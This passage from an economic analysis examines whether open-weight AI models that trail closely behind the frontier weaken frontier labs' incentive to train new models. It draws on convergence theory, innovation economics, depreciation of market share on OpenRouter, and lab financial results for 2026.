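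Lambert's remedy is a consortium in which companies that depend on open models share the cost of training one. Each might pay a tenth or even a fiftieth of the total, and in return influence the model's design or get early access. His instinct is that the idea will fail, because training a good model takes a single team with a clear purpose, but he expects that companies will eventually be forced into it because they need open models.

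### When cheap models catch up for good

A developer that can't raise its budget may still catch up eventually, at least on some tasks. Hans Gundlach and colleagues argued this in 2025, and *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) works out when it holds. The paper compares a leader that multiplies its training spending every year with a follower that spends the same amount every year. Both benefit as chips get cheaper and methods improve.

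Let *s* be the factor by which this shared progress increases the effective compute a dollar buys each year, and *i* the factor by which the leader raises its spending each year. If both start with effective compute C₀ and the follower's spending stays constant, then after *t* years the follower has C₀sᵗ and the leader has C₀(si)ᵗ. The leader's advantage in compute grows without limit.

Its advantage in performance may not. A language model's loss measures how badly it predicts text, and the part that training can remove falls roughly as A·C⁻ᵅ, where C is effective compute, A is a constant and α lies between 0 and 1. The difference between the follower's loss and the leader's is therefore

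A(C₀sᵗ)⁻ᵅ − A(C₀(si)ᵗ)⁻ᵅ

This gap starts at zero, widens as the leader pulls ahead, and then shrinks back towards zero because both terms do. Fogelson and colleagues prove that the gap eventually vanishes on any measure with an upper limit, if performance rises smoothly and never falls as compute grows. On a test marked out of 100, for example, both developers eventually score close to 100.

Most measures without an upper limit behave differently. Under some mild conditions on the shape of the curve, the gap vanishes if performance rises more slowly than log log C, a function that grows extremely slowly, and persists if performance rises faster. If performance rose exactly as log log C, the gap would settle at a constant. The length of task that a model can complete rises much faster than log log C, so the leader keeps its advantage on that measure.

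A follower's models can get closer to the leader's on one measure while falling further behind on another. Suppose a task consists of independent steps and one failed step ruins it. At first the leader's model fails 1% of steps and the follower's fails 2%. Some years later the rates are 0.1% and 0.4%. The gap in failure rates has shrunk from 1 percentage point to 0.3, but at the same overall success rate, the leader's model can now complete tasks about four times as long as the follower's can, up from about twice as long.

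| Measure | Leader | Follower | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on a ten-step task, at first | 90.4% | 81.7% | 8.7 points |
| Success on a ten-step task, later | 99.0% | 96.1% | 2.9 points |
| Task length at 50% success, at first | 69 steps | 34 steps | 35 steps |
| Task length at 50% success, later | 693 steps | 173 steps | 520 steps |

A customer who checks the work every ten steps would have less and less reason to pay for the leader's model, while one who wants to leave the model alone for as long as possible would see the leader's advantage grow. Real models can notice and repair some of their mistakes, so the exact step counts mean little, but the two customers would still disagree about whether the gap is closing.

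Chess is an example of complete convergence. The strongest programs still improve with more compute, but a program on a cheap phone can already beat the world champion, and most players need nothing better. Stronger AI models can likewise add little danger if most of the harm from an ability becomes possible once a model passes a fixed threshold.

This theory is about the long run, and the gap can widen for years before it closes. If leaders keep their best methods secret, shared progress slows and convergence takes longer. Convergence also doesn't help a follower when only the best model wins, as with a contract that goes to the top scorer, because the leader stays slightly ahead throughout.

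The theory also assumes that leaders can keep raising their spending. Fogelson and colleagues note that if revenue stops growing fast enough to justify the expense, the compute gap may shrink. Until then, a follower on a fixed budget can expect to catch up only on tasks where performance has a natural ceiling. It has to raise its spending along with the leaders' to stay within months of them on increasingly long tasks. Meta, Amazon, Nvidia and Alibaba could probably afford that, but Moonshot and Z.ai would need investors to keep funding ever larger models that anyone can download.

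## Does a close follower weaken the incentive to train the next model?

A close open-weight follower limits what a frontier lab can charge, but the lab may still want to train its next model. *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter* (Gilbert, 2006) defines the incentive to innovate as the profit a firm can earn if it invests in research minus the profit it would earn if it didn't. A free rival lowers both profits, so the lab's incentive to train grows if the old model's profit falls by more than the new model's, and shrinks if it falls by less.

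### What customers will pay above free

Suppose a single lab sells one closed model. For simplicity, assume that running a model costs nothing, so the best open-weight model is free to use. Let f(x) be the daily value to each customer of a model that cost x to train. If the open-weight model cost x and the lab's model cost more, y, a customer will pay the lab at most f(y) − f(x) per day. With n customers, the lab earns nm(f(y) − f(x)) over m days, so a better open-weight model reduces its revenue.

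Now suppose the lab can replace its model with a better one that costs z to train. Before paying for the training, it gains

nm(f(z) − f(x)) − nm(f(y) − f(x)) = nm(f(z) − f(y))

The open-weight model's value, f(x), cancels out because it reduces the revenue from either closed model by the same amount. The lab earns less, but the upgrade still adds the same amount of revenue.

Suppose a lab has 1 million customers for 200 days, and each values the open-weight model at $4 a day, the lab's current model at $6 and the upgrade at $10. The current model earns the $2 difference per customer per day, or $400 million in total. The upgrade earns $6, or $1.2 billion, which is a gain of $800 million. If the open-weight model had been worth $5 from the start, the lab would have earned $200 million with the current model and $1 billion with the upgrade, so the gain would still have been $800 million.

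*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) reaches a similar result for spending on safety. In its model, businesses that can switch to an open-weight model pay lower fees to their AI provider, but investment in safety doesn't change.

### When the free model overtakes the current one

The result changes once the lab expects an open-weight model better than the one it already sells. Suppose the free model stays at $4 for 100 days and then improves.

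| Daily value of the free model from day 100 | Revenue without the upgrade | Revenue with the upgrade | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4 (no change) | $400 million | $1,200 million | $800 million |
| $5 | $300 million | $1,100 million | $800 million |
| $6 | $200 million | $1,000 million | $800 million |
| $8 | $200 million | $800 million | $600 million |
| $10 | $200 million | $600 million | $400 million |

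Until the free model is worth $6, each improvement to it reduces revenue from the current model and the upgrade equally. Beyond that, the current model already earns nothing, so further improvements to the free model reduce only the upgrade's revenue.

The gain also depends on when the $8 model arrives. If it arrives on day T, the gain is $400 million plus $2 million for each day before T. A $700 million training run recovers its cost only if the free model takes at least 150 days to arrive. If it arrives after 100 days, the lab loses $100 million on the run.

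But a lab that decides against the training run has no revenue after day 100. It finishes the period with $200 million, while a lab that upgrades finishes with $100 million ($800 million minus the cost of training) and still has customers. Not upgrading looks better only because the calculation stops at day 200. If a lab with customers on that day is worth over $100 million more than one without, it should upgrade.

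### One seller, identical customers, no debts

The assumption of a single seller is the least realistic. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) measures concentration among sellers of AI models with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, the sum of the squares of each seller's percentage market share. The index fell from 4,558 in early 2023 to 2,086 in early 2026, equivalent to a market going from about two equal sellers to about five.

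Suppose a second lab also has a $6 model. If customers see no difference between the two, each lab undercuts the other until neither earns anything, even though the free model is worth only $4. A lab that upgrades alone can charge $4 a day and make $100 million after paying for a $700 million training run. If both upgrade, the price falls to zero again and each loses $700 million. The free model doesn't affect these outcomes until it passes $6, because until then each lab's closest rival is the other lab.

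Real models differ in what they do well, which keeps prices from collapsing and means the free model helps limit what both labs can charge. The ranking still matters. When Kimi K3 came out in July 2026, Interconnects' *Kimi K3* placed it third, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. At that point, the two leading labs were a greater threat to each other than Kimi K3 was to either.

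Customers also differ. Suppose half of them do routine work and value the upgrade at $6, no more than the current model. The other half run long, difficult jobs and value it at $14, so the average is still $10. The free model that arrives on day 100 is worth $6 for routine work but only $5 for the long jobs. If the lab can charge each group a different price, it still gains $800 million by upgrading, because the routine customers would never have paid extra for the upgrade and the others prefer even the old closed model to the free one. The pattern in real tests is similar, with open-weight models lagging furthest on long tasks.

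Commitments to buy computing power strengthen the incentive to train. Suppose $300 million of the $700 million pays for computing power that the lab has already promised to buy. If the lab doesn't train the next model, it earns $200 million but owes $300 million, so it loses $100 million. If it does, it still makes $100 million. Training, a bad investment for a lab without commitments, is now the better choice unless the lab can rent the idle chips to somebody else. Anthropic's enormous compute commitments make this example more realistic than the one without commitments.

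### A lab that runs only because it is chased

The example so far assumes a lab that cares only about money, but a cautious lab might give up some profit to avoid pushing the frontier forward. While the free model stays at $4, holding back costs this lab $100 million (the $800 million gain minus the $700 million for training), and it keeps a business that earns $2 million a day. It may well accept that. If it expects the free model to reach $8 on day 100, holding back means going out of business, so it trains. The follower thus leads the cautious lab to train the next model, even though it also makes that model a worse investment.

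This reversal occurs only if the lab faces a threshold such as bankruptcy. If the lab merely counts each step forward as a fixed cost, the open-weight model affects it the same way it affects any other lab.

Economists know this mechanism from other industries. *Competition and Innovation* (Aghion, Bloom and colleagues, 2005) describes a 1983 model by Hart in which managers care more about keeping the firm afloat and keeping their jobs than about profit. Stronger competition makes these managers work harder, but the effect disappears if they value money enough. An earlier version of the paper also predicted that firms under pressure from debt may innovate more, especially where competition is weak.

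Prestige can have a similar effect, because having the best model attracts attention and helps to recruit researchers. The developer of the best open-weight model might be content to slow down until somebody publishes a better one, and then speed up its next release. Founders of AI companies tend to be unusually confident that they will succeed, so poor prospects may take years to discourage them, and until then a close rival only makes them hurry. Governments may also pay for training regardless of the commercial return.

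### What economists learned from other industries

Economists have disagreed since the 1960s about whether a firm that is already ahead has more or less reason to innovate. *Product Innovation Incentives* summarizes Kenneth Arrow's 1962 result that a monopolist that fears no rival has less incentive to invest in a better production process than a competitive firm does, because part of what the monopolist earns from the invention only replaces profit it already earned. This is known as the replacement effect. In the example, the lab's new model earns $6 a day, but $2 of that replaces the old model's profit.

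Arrow's ranking may not carry over to AI, because labs mostly sell better products rather than make the same product more cheaply. *Product Innovation Incentives* finds that the ranking can reverse for new products. In its main comparison, a monopolist has more incentive to innovate than a firm facing a rival that sells the old product, provided the new product is of higher quality.

A lab that expects a challenger has a further reason to invest. Suppose that if the lab doesn't build the $10 model, a newcomer will. The newcomer could charge only $4 a day, because the lab would still be offering its $6 model, and the lab would earn nothing. If the lab builds the $10 model itself, it keeps the whole $6, so the upgrade is worth more to the lab than to the newcomer. Gilbert and Newbery argued in 1982 that this difference would make leaders invest early and stay ahead.

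Reinganum (1984), in *Uncertain Innovation and the Persistence of Monopoly*, showed that this conclusion depends on research succeeding for certain. If nobody knows when the breakthrough will come, the leader keeps earning from its old product until somebody succeeds. Its own success would end those earnings sooner, while a challenger has none to lose. In Reinganum's model the leader therefore invests less than the challenger and is more likely than not to lose the next round. Etro, in *Innovation by Leaders*, finds the opposite when anyone can enter the race and the leader can commit to its investment in advance. Somebody will end the leader's current profits whatever it does, so it has no reason to protect them.

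Frontier labs are closer to Etro's case, because profits from an old model don't last long. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) finds that model versions lose revenue share quickly as they age. Open-weight followers speed up this loss, which leaves a leader with little reason to protect its old model. But they also reduce the reward for replacing it. After day 100 in the example, the lab has no profit from the old model left to protect, but the upgrade adds only $2 a day, down from $4.

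Open-weight developers are a poor fit for the prediction in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* that a follower drops out unless it can hope to jump ahead, even if its chance of winning is almost as good as the leader's. A patent has only one winner, but a second-best AI model still attracts users. Developers such as Amazon and Nvidia also profit from an open model without needing it to be the best.

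### Escaping a close rival

Aghion and colleagues tried to explain why competition seems to encourage innovation in some industries and discourage it in others. In their model, two firms compete in each industry. When they are level, competition keeps their profits low, and a firm that moves one step ahead earns much more. Tougher competition makes being level less profitable, so level firms do more research to get ahead. A follower does less, because it would earn little even if it caught up.

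The amount of research that each level firm does is

n₀ = √(h² + 2Δπ₁) − h

Here π₁ is the leader's profit, and h is the rate at which a follower catches up by copying, without any research of its own. The parameter Δ ranges from 1/2, when level firms fully cooperate on price, to 1, when they compete away all their profit.

This copying rate, h, is the part of the model most relevant to open weights. A higher h lowers n₀, because copying ends any lead sooner. But it also brings the firms level again sooner, and level firms are the ones trying to move the frontier. The table uses the paper's formulas with invented values of 0.5 for π₁ and 1 for Δ. A copying rate of 1 means copying alone closes the gap in one period on average.

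| Copying rate | Research by each level firm | Share of time the firms are level | Frontier steps per period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 20% | 0.36 |
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 35% | 0.43 |
| 1 | 0.41 | 56% | 0.46 |
| 2 | 0.24 | 81% | 0.38 |
| 5 | 0.10 | 96% | 0.19 |

With these values, faster copying speeds up the frontier at first, even though each firm tries less hard. When copying becomes very fast, a lead is worth little and the frontier slows down.

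Innovation also follows an inverted U as competition increases. Aghion and colleagues found that it rose and then fell among 311 British firms in 17 industries between 1973 and 1994. They measured innovation by counting patents, giving more weight to those that later patents cited often. Because innovation can also change how competitive an industry is, they checked the result using privatizations, European market reforms and competition rulings, which changed competition for reasons other than the firms' innovation, and still found an inverted U. *Product Market Competition, Creative Destruction and Innovation*, by Griffith and Van Reenen, reviews the research that followed.

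AI is hard to place on that curve. The peak in the British data came where profit, after the cost of capital, was about 5% of sales. If we count only the cost of serving customers, Wing's estimate puts frontier labs' margins far above that, so they would be on the side where more competition means more innovation. If we also count training, a lab that spends more on it than it earns from serving has a negative margin, which would put it on the other side, where more competition means less innovation.

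The structure of the race looks like the case in which firms innovate to escape close rivals. Frontier labs are close to level with one another, and on SemiAnalysis's dates, each new release usually faces a competing frontier model well before an open-weight model catches up.

In Aghion and colleagues' model, a leader never innovates while it is ahead, because the follower would automatically copy its previous step and stay one step behind. They assumed automatic copying for simplicity. A frontier lab can get more than one step ahead of open-weight models and charge more as a result, which gives it a reason to keep innovating.

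A small change to the earlier example shows how a close follower could strengthen that reason. Suppose customers won't pay for an advantage worth less than $1 a day. If the free model is worth $4 a day, the current model earns $2 and the upgrade earns $6, so upgrading adds $4. If the free model is worth $5.50 throughout, the current model earns nothing and the upgrade earns $4.50, so upgrading adds $4.50. Over 200 days, the gain from upgrading rises from $800 million to $900 million. The close follower leaves the lab poorer whether or not it upgrades, but a training run that costs $850 million is worth paying for only when the follower is close.

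The same follower has the opposite effect if it improves much further, because it then reduces revenue from the upgrade, while the old model has no revenue left to lose. Open-weight models near the level of a lab's current product may therefore encourage it to train the next model, while the prospect of one near the level of its next product discourages it.

### The argument from thinner margins

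In July 2026, days after K3 appeared, people argued publicly over whether open weights discourage investment. Dean Ball, who had worked at the White House and recently joined OpenAI, called open-weight models "inherently decelerationist". According to The Decoder's *Just like DeepSeek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs*, his reason was that they slow further investment in AI. He said he was surprised that people who want faster progress welcome them.

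Many who attacked the post assumed that Ball was speaking for OpenAI, which does have an interest in the question. But Lambert, who wants more open models, thought Ball was right. Lambert argues that open-weight models reduce closed labs' margins, so the labs have less profit to put into future models. He says investors then expect the labs to be worth less in the long run and give them less money.

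In the example, the two steps reinforce each other. If the free model stays at $4, a lab that pays $700 million for the upgrade has $500 million left for the model after that. If an $8 model arrives on day 100, the lab has $100 million left. If the next model costs $1.4 billion, the lab then has to raise $1.3 billion instead of $900 million, just as investors are becoming less willing to fund it.

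Lambert doesn't think these effects are strong enough to stop OpenAI and Anthropic from remaining among the most valuable companies. He expects slower progress towards the most powerful models and welcomes it, because society would have more time to deal with new capabilities and power would be less concentrated in a few labs.

Open-weight models are only one source of pressure on margins. Big Technology's *AI Model Prices Are Falling At The Worst Moment* lists three new models in eight days that threatened the leaders' prices. K3 was open-weight, but Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 and SpaceX's Grok 4.5 were closed, and Grok cost less than half as much as Claude Opus 4.8. There would therefore have been a price war that month even without open-weight models.

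K3 wasn't especially cheap either. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) compares the cost of running a standard set of evaluations on each model. K3 cost $2,437, which was 29% less than GPT-5.6 Sol and 57% less than Claude Fable 5, but almost four times as much as Grok 4.5. It was also the slowest of the six models compared. Because customers still have to pay to run an open-weight model, its availability lowers what they will pay a lab by less than the open-weight model's full value.

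Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, adds that the best model can still command a large premium. For much of his own use, he would pay ten times as much for Fable or Sol as for the slightly older GPT-5.5 or Opus. He also objects to the word "decelerationist" because an open release lets every other developer build on it, which helps rivals catch up and may move the frontier forward. He thinks the loss of profit would probably outweigh these effects if the law forced labs to publish their frontier models, but he doesn't say that it does now.

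Taboga mainly argues that open-weight models move profits around the industry without eliminating them. Customers buy a service, not just weights, and may stay with a lab because its model is built into software they already use, it can handle their volume, or they trust its contracts. Suppose these advantages are worth an extra $2 a day in the example. The free model, worth $8 a day, then only just wipes out the current model's revenue. The gain from upgrading returns to $800 million, so the $700 million training run pays for itself again.

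The eighteen months after DeepSeek R1's release support this reasonably well. Open-weight models spread quickly, but people also used closed models more, and demand for AI chips didn't decline. This is weaker evidence about the next eighteen months, because R1's successors are closer to the frontier on long tasks than R1 was.

Market prices offer a rough test of Lambert's second step. From the close of trading on 15 July to the close on 17 July, futures linked to the value of Anthropic fell 1.8% and those linked to OpenAI fell 5.0%. These futures traded on cryptocurrency exchanges, possibly with few buyers and sellers. Over the same days, chip stocks fell generally and the war between the United States and Iran escalated again. Taboga therefore doesn't attribute the falls to K3.

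The largest losses were elsewhere, though the same reservations apply. Z.ai, which trades as Zhipu AI, fell 35.1% and MiniMax fell 17.1%. Neither has much other business to protect it, while Alibaba, which does, fell only 0.7%. If K3 did cause these falls, a strong open-weight release can make it harder for the next open-weight developer to raise money. With fewer developers able to follow, the frontier labs would have a longer lead and more time to earn back the cost of a new model.

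## How much does a lead of a few months earn?

A new closed model loses most of its market share within months, mainly to other new models. The most detailed evidence comes from *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* by Yukun Zhang, Tianyang Zhang and Qiqi Xu, which tracks sales on the model-routing service OpenRouter. The December 2026 version covers 451 products from 41 developers over the 138 weeks ending in October 2026.

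### Half the market share in twelve weeks

The study treats each version of a model as a separate product. A version's weights never change after release and developers rarely change its list price, so when it loses market share, it is almost always because customers prefer something else.

Zhang, Zhang and Xu estimated each model version's revenue from its token usage and list prices. They measured declines from its share of the platform's revenue four weeks after launch, because customers need a few weeks to adopt a new model. Their main sample is 62 frontier versions, defined as those among the most capable 10% on sale when they came out. The median version lost half of its share in the next twelve weeks, three quarters in twenty weeks and about 96% in a year. OpenAI's GPT-4o reached 18% of the platform's revenue but had less than 1% a year after launch.

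Newer versions from other developers took 84% of the lost share, and the developer's own newer versions took 14%. These figures assume that a customer leaving one Claude model is no more likely than anyone else to choose another Claude model. Without that assumption, the developer's own newer versions take about a third, though rivals still take more. Price cuts on older models explain almost none of the loss. The count of rivals combines open-weight developers with other frontier labs, so it doesn't show how much of the loss is due to open-weight models.

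The study also offers a formula for the speed of the loss:

yearly decay = θ × (1 − s) × g

Here θ is how strongly customers respond to capability, s is the version's market share, and g is how fast its competitors improve. The study measures capability in standard deviations across the models on sale and estimates θ at 2.74, which means that a model one standard deviation better than another at the same price would have about fifteen times its share. The frontier rose by 1.03 standard deviations a year, and the average frontier version had 1.6% of the market, so the formula gives 2.74 × 0.984 × 1.03, or about 2.78. Because this is a logarithmic rate, the version should keep e^−2.78, or about 6%, of its share after a year. The losses to other products that the study measured would leave it with about 8%.

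### A small share of a much larger market

When the market is growing, a version that loses 96% of its share loses a smaller percentage of its revenue. Sales on OpenRouter grew about twelvefold during a typical frontier version's first year, so a version whose share fell to a twelfth of what it was would earn as much as before. Among the 28 frontier versions still on sale after a year, median revenue fell by only 8%.

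That figure understates how fast versions lose revenue. It leaves out versions that developers withdrew within the year, which had been declining faster, and OpenRouter grew faster than the labs did. If OpenRouter had grown only as fast as OpenAI's total revenue, roughly 3-fold a year, the versions counted would have lost 78% of their revenue. At Anthropic's growth rate, roughly 4.5-fold a year, they would have lost 67%.

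Market growth also determines how much a version earns before a free model catches up. The table is for a hypothetical version whose share halves every twelve weeks and whose developer withdraws it after 16 months, the median in the study.

| Growth of the market per year | Lifetime revenue earned in the first four months | In the first six months |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 79% |
| 3-fold | 51% | 67% |
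| 4.5-fold | 45% | 61% |
| 12-fold | 32% | 46% |

If every remaining customer left on the day an open-weight model caught up, a lab with a four-month lead in a market growing 3-fold would still collect half of what the version could have earned. Shortening the lead from six months to four would cost the lab 16% of the lifetime total. The real cost is probably lower, since many customers stay, and by the fourth month the version has already lost about 63% of its share.

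Whether half is enough depends on the cost of development. Zhang, Zhang and Xu calculate that, if the market grows as fast as the labs' own revenue, a version with a 60% margin after serving costs must reach an annual sales rate of 2.6 to 3.1 times its development cost within about a month of launch. If sales stopped after four months, the rate would have to be about six times the development cost.

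They also compared revenue with cost for ten closed versions. At the same margin, the median version earned 2.6 times the cost of its final training run, but the ratio ranged from 0.1 to 28 and most of the cost estimates are unreliable. OpenAI and Anthropic each spent more than ten times as much on research computing in 2025 as on the final runs of the versions they released that year. A typical version therefore earned enough to cover its own final run but not its share of the research behind it.

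### What a lab keeps for the next version

Some of the research behind a model version remains useful after that version is replaced. The lab reuses its data, methods, infrastructure and often a partly trained base model in the next version, and competitors can make these obsolete only by overtaking the lab as a whole.

The study measures how long this second asset lasts using 47 occasions on which a developer's own release improved its position relative to the five leading developers. On average, the developer was 0.51 standard deviations ahead in the month of release, 0.33 ahead six months later and 0.20 ahead after a year. The estimated loss is roughly 40% to 50% a year, compared with 96% for a version. The evidence is limited, and the uncertainty range for the main estimate is 16% to 76%.

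This difference helps explain how Anthropic earned more on OpenRouter than any other developer in 106 of 116 weeks, although none of its models stayed popular for long. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had more than 80% of the platform's paid revenue in early 2025. Four weeks after its successor came out, that share had fallen by three quarters, but Anthropic kept much of the business because the successor was also its own model.

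Releasing new models is an expensive way to keep market share. The study estimates that 76 to 86 cents of every dollar spent on new versions goes to replacing capability that competitors have made obsolete. A lab with 27% of the market that stopped releasing models would lose about 87% of its share within a year.

### What a closer free model changes

An appendix to the study measures the gap between the best closed model and the best open-weight one. Between early 2024 and spring 2026, this gap fell from 0.76 to 0.39 standard deviations. At the frontier's pace of improvement, that is equivalent to going from about nine months to four and a half, which agrees well with Epoch AI's estimates.

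In a worked example where a free alternative starts with a 19% market share and three labs have 27% each, a narrowing of that size raises the free alternative's share to 39% and leaves each lab with about 20%. If all three labs stopped improving their models while the free one kept pace with the frontier, each would lose 41% of its share in a year with the original gap and 66% with the narrower one.

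In the simple example, the free model's value cancelled out of the gain from upgrading because customers were identical. Here customers differ, and some leave whenever the free model improves, so an upgrade raises revenue on fewer sales. With prices held fixed, a better rival reduces the value of an improvement for any lab with less than 68% of the market. Putting the shares of 27% and 20% into the study's formula gives a fall of about a fifth in that value. By this estimate, a close follower weakens the incentive to train but leaves most of it.

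The weak point is how the free alternative is measured. In the theory it is an open-weight model sold at cost, but in the data it is a mix of free tiers, small models and other traffic that could not be matched to a benchmarked version. Large open-weight models, such as DeepSeek's, count as ordinary paid rivals. The 19% is therefore a rough stand-in for the free alternative in the theory, and everything calculated from it is rough too.

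The appendix also models the release race as a game between two labs. Each month, each lab decides whether to pay for a new release or let its current version age. The table compares how many releases each lab makes per year when the labs compete, when they act as a cartel to maximize joint profit, and when a planner decides for both, counting the benefit to customers as well as profit.

| Cost of a release, as a share of annual market revenue | Competing labs | Cartel | Planner |
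|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 6 | 4 | 12 |
| 0.6% | 4 | 3 | 12 |
| 4% | 1.5 | 1.3 | 4 |
| 6% | 1.2 | 1.1 | 4 |

Competing labs take turns leading. At the lowest cost in the table, the leader changes twelve times a year. For costs between 1% and 3%, no stable pattern was found, because each lab kept wanting to change its plan in response to the other's.

The planner would choose more releases because customers gain more from a better model than they pay for it. A lab that improves its model also takes profit from other labs, which is no gain to society, but the study estimates that this lost profit is only 74 cents for every dollar of benefit that customers get without paying. Labs therefore invest less than would be best for society. When open-weight models are closer behind, the 74 cents falls to 51 and the shortfall in investment grows, because more of the customers a lab wins come from the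 free model, and nobody loses profit when they switch.

This conclusion depends on several assumptions, including a particular form of demand and rivals that don't change their plans in response. The most important one for safety is that the planner counts profits and customers' gains but not accidents, misuse or other harm to third parties. A planner who counted those harms might well want fewer releases than the labs do. The game also assumes that the frontier advances at a fixed pace whatever the labs decide, so it models only when they sell new capability and can't show whether competition creates it faster.

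### What Anthropic and OpenAI actually earned

OpenRouter's customers switch models unusually easily. Its data leave out large companies with negotiated contracts, which test a new model against their own systems before switching. The data also leave out the labs' consumer apps, where the lab usually moves everyone to the new version on release day. For those customers, companies' financial accounts are a better guide.

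Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) added results through September to the prospectus. The table combines figures from *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) and *Anthropic* (Sacra, 2026), a profile by a company that researches private firms. The adjusted margin leaves out pay in shares and non-cash donations.

| | Second quarter of 2026 | Third quarter of 2026 |
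|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Compute and infrastructure | $5.6 billion | $9.9 billion |
| Operating profit or loss | $0.97 billion profit | $0.57 billion loss |
| Adjusted operating margin | 19% | 15% |

Anthropic's third-quarter loss is weak evidence about the effect of competition from free models. The loss includes about $2 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' donations, and Nolan reports that Anthropic blames it mainly on compute bought at short notice, which costs much more than compute under long contracts. Sales had exceeded the company's plans. Its revenue had reached $33.2 billion by September, whereas Muppidi's *Anthropic Hikes 2026 Revenue Forecast 20%* reports that earlier in the year it expected at most $18 billion for all of 2026.

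Price competition has cost Anthropic surprisingly little so far. Between the second quarter and the third, when Kimi K3 came out, lower prices on new versions and contract discounts reduced its revenue by about $600 million, around 3% of what it would otherwise have earned.

The bigger change is that sales now cover the research as well. In 2025, by Epoch AI's reconstruction from press reports, Anthropic spent $2.7 billion on serving customers and $4.1 billion on training, against revenue of $4.5 billion. After serving costs it had $1.8 billion left, less than half of what training cost. In the first nine months of 2026, it spent $18.8 billion on compute and infrastructure of all kinds and had $14.4 billion of revenue left over for staff and everything else. (The margin of 85% that Palazzolo, in *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*, takes from the prospectus can't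 be what remains after all compute, which used up 58% of revenue in the third quarter.)

OpenAI's figures are older and much worse. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* gives OpenAI's audited results for 2025, which the writer Ed Zitron obtained and the Financial Times verified. OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion, so it took in about 38 cents for each dollar it spent. Almost half of that spending went to Microsoft, its largest supplier of compute. Zhang, Zhang and Xu attribute $3.5 billion of OpenAI's computing costs in 2025 to users who paid nothing, so its losses are a poor measure of what a lead earns from paying customers.

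Anthropic's customers seem much less fickle than OpenRouter's. Sacra reports net revenue retention of about 900%, meaning that customers from a year earlier now spend about nine times as much in total, even counting those who left or cut back. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* cites a November 2025 survey of 495 American business decision-makers by Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic. The survey put Anthropic's share of companies' spending on language models at 40%, up from 12% in 2023.

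A customer can spend nine times as much on Claude while giving most of its new work to another provider, so retention of 900% is limited evidence of loyalty. Companies often use both OpenAI and Anthropic and move work between them after each release. The legal software company Spellbook moved much of its model spending to OpenAI after Anthropic began selling a competing legal product. Five customers also account for about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue.

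Few of these customers have committed to keep buying. At the end of September, Anthropic had contracts for $13.8 billion of future revenue, less than its revenue in the third quarter. It also had $69.8 billion in compute and other commitments to pay over the next twelve months. A lab in that position needs its next model to sell as well as the last one, whatever its margin on each sale.

### A commodity or a premium product?

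Two forecasts of where this leads are common. In one, models become a commodity, like electricity, and their price falls to the cost of running them. In the other, customers keep paying a premium for frontier models for difficult tasks, which are a minority, and use free models for the rest.

Alderson compares open-weight models to generic drugs. When a generic version arrives, a drug company cuts its price and relies on newer treatments for profit. The comparison supports the premium forecast, but a frontier lab has months to recover its costs, while patents give a drug company years.

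Falling prices are the main evidence for the commodity forecast. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) found that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 each year between April 2024 and November 2025. Open-weight models offered the best value at low and medium cost. But closed models had the highest scores, and the cost of running the best model available at the time rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, because newer models are larger and do more reasoning before they answer. Some customers evidently use their savings to buy better models.

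Claude Fable 5.1 costs $50 per million output tokens and Kimi K3.1 Pro costs $10, although the two are level on Raschka's index. The difference per task may not be fivefold, because models use different numbers of tokens for the same job. Even so, customers are clearly paying for something the index doesn't measure.

The same pattern appears across all of OpenRouter. In late May 2026, Anthropic had about 42% of the platform's revenue from 11% of its tokens, according to Matsuoka (2026), in *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026–2030*. Anthropic's average token therefore earned almost six times as much as the average token from everyone else. It took this large share of revenue even though the market was becoming a commodity by volume. Requests to models costing less than $1 per million input tokens grew from 18% of the total in January to 41% in June.

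The right forecast may depend on the task. Zhang, Zhang and Xu estimated how fast frontier versions lose share and how much capability matters separately for each kind of use.

| Use | Share of classified tokens | Time to lose half its share | Advantage in share from being one standard deviation better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 51% | 9 weeks | 21 times |
| Technology | 22% | 14 weeks | 8 times |
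| Science | 10% | 15 weeks | 6 times |
| Role-play | 10% | 29 weeks | 9 times |
| Translation | 1% | No measurable loss | 6 times |
| Trivia | 0.1% | 37 weeks | 1.7 times |

Programmers pay for the best model and switch as soon as a better one appears, while people who translate text tend to keep the model they have. The estimates of advantage in the last column are imprecise, and the formula wrongly predicts that translation models lose share too. But programming makes up half of the classified traffic, so demand for frontier models isn't niche, at least among OpenRouter's users.

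A premium that depends on being the best is also fragile, because the customers who pay extra for a better programming model are the ones most willing to leave it. The platform-wide estimate of θ fell from 3.19 before May 2025 to 2.56 afterwards, though the earlier figure is too uncertain to prove a change. The drop might be an early sign that customers care less about capability, but the authors suspect that the most popular models had become more alike.

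### When memory is scarce

Matsuoka, a computer scientist at Japan's RIKEN research institute, has quantified both forecasts. He starts from a shortage of fast memory chips, which limits how cheaply anyone can run a large model. According to PitchBook (2026), this is because the hardware has to read the entire model from this memory to produce each token of an answer. Open weights don't remove that cost. In 2026, a company buying new chips pays about 3.2 times as much to move the same amount of data as one whose older chips are already paid for. Owners of older chips can therefore charge less for routine work than newcomers can.

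He expects the compute used in a frontier training run to grow 2.5-fold a year. If the cost of a unit of compute falls by 25% a year, a run that costs $1.5 billion in 2026 will cost about $18 billion in 2030, since 1.5 × (2.5 × 0.75)⁴ ≈ 18.5. If the memory shortage lasts and the cost of compute falls by only 10% a year, the run will cost about $38 billion. Matching the previous frontier will cost only about $5 million. Frontier labs would then resemble luxury carmakers, which have to recover their development costs from a small group of customers.

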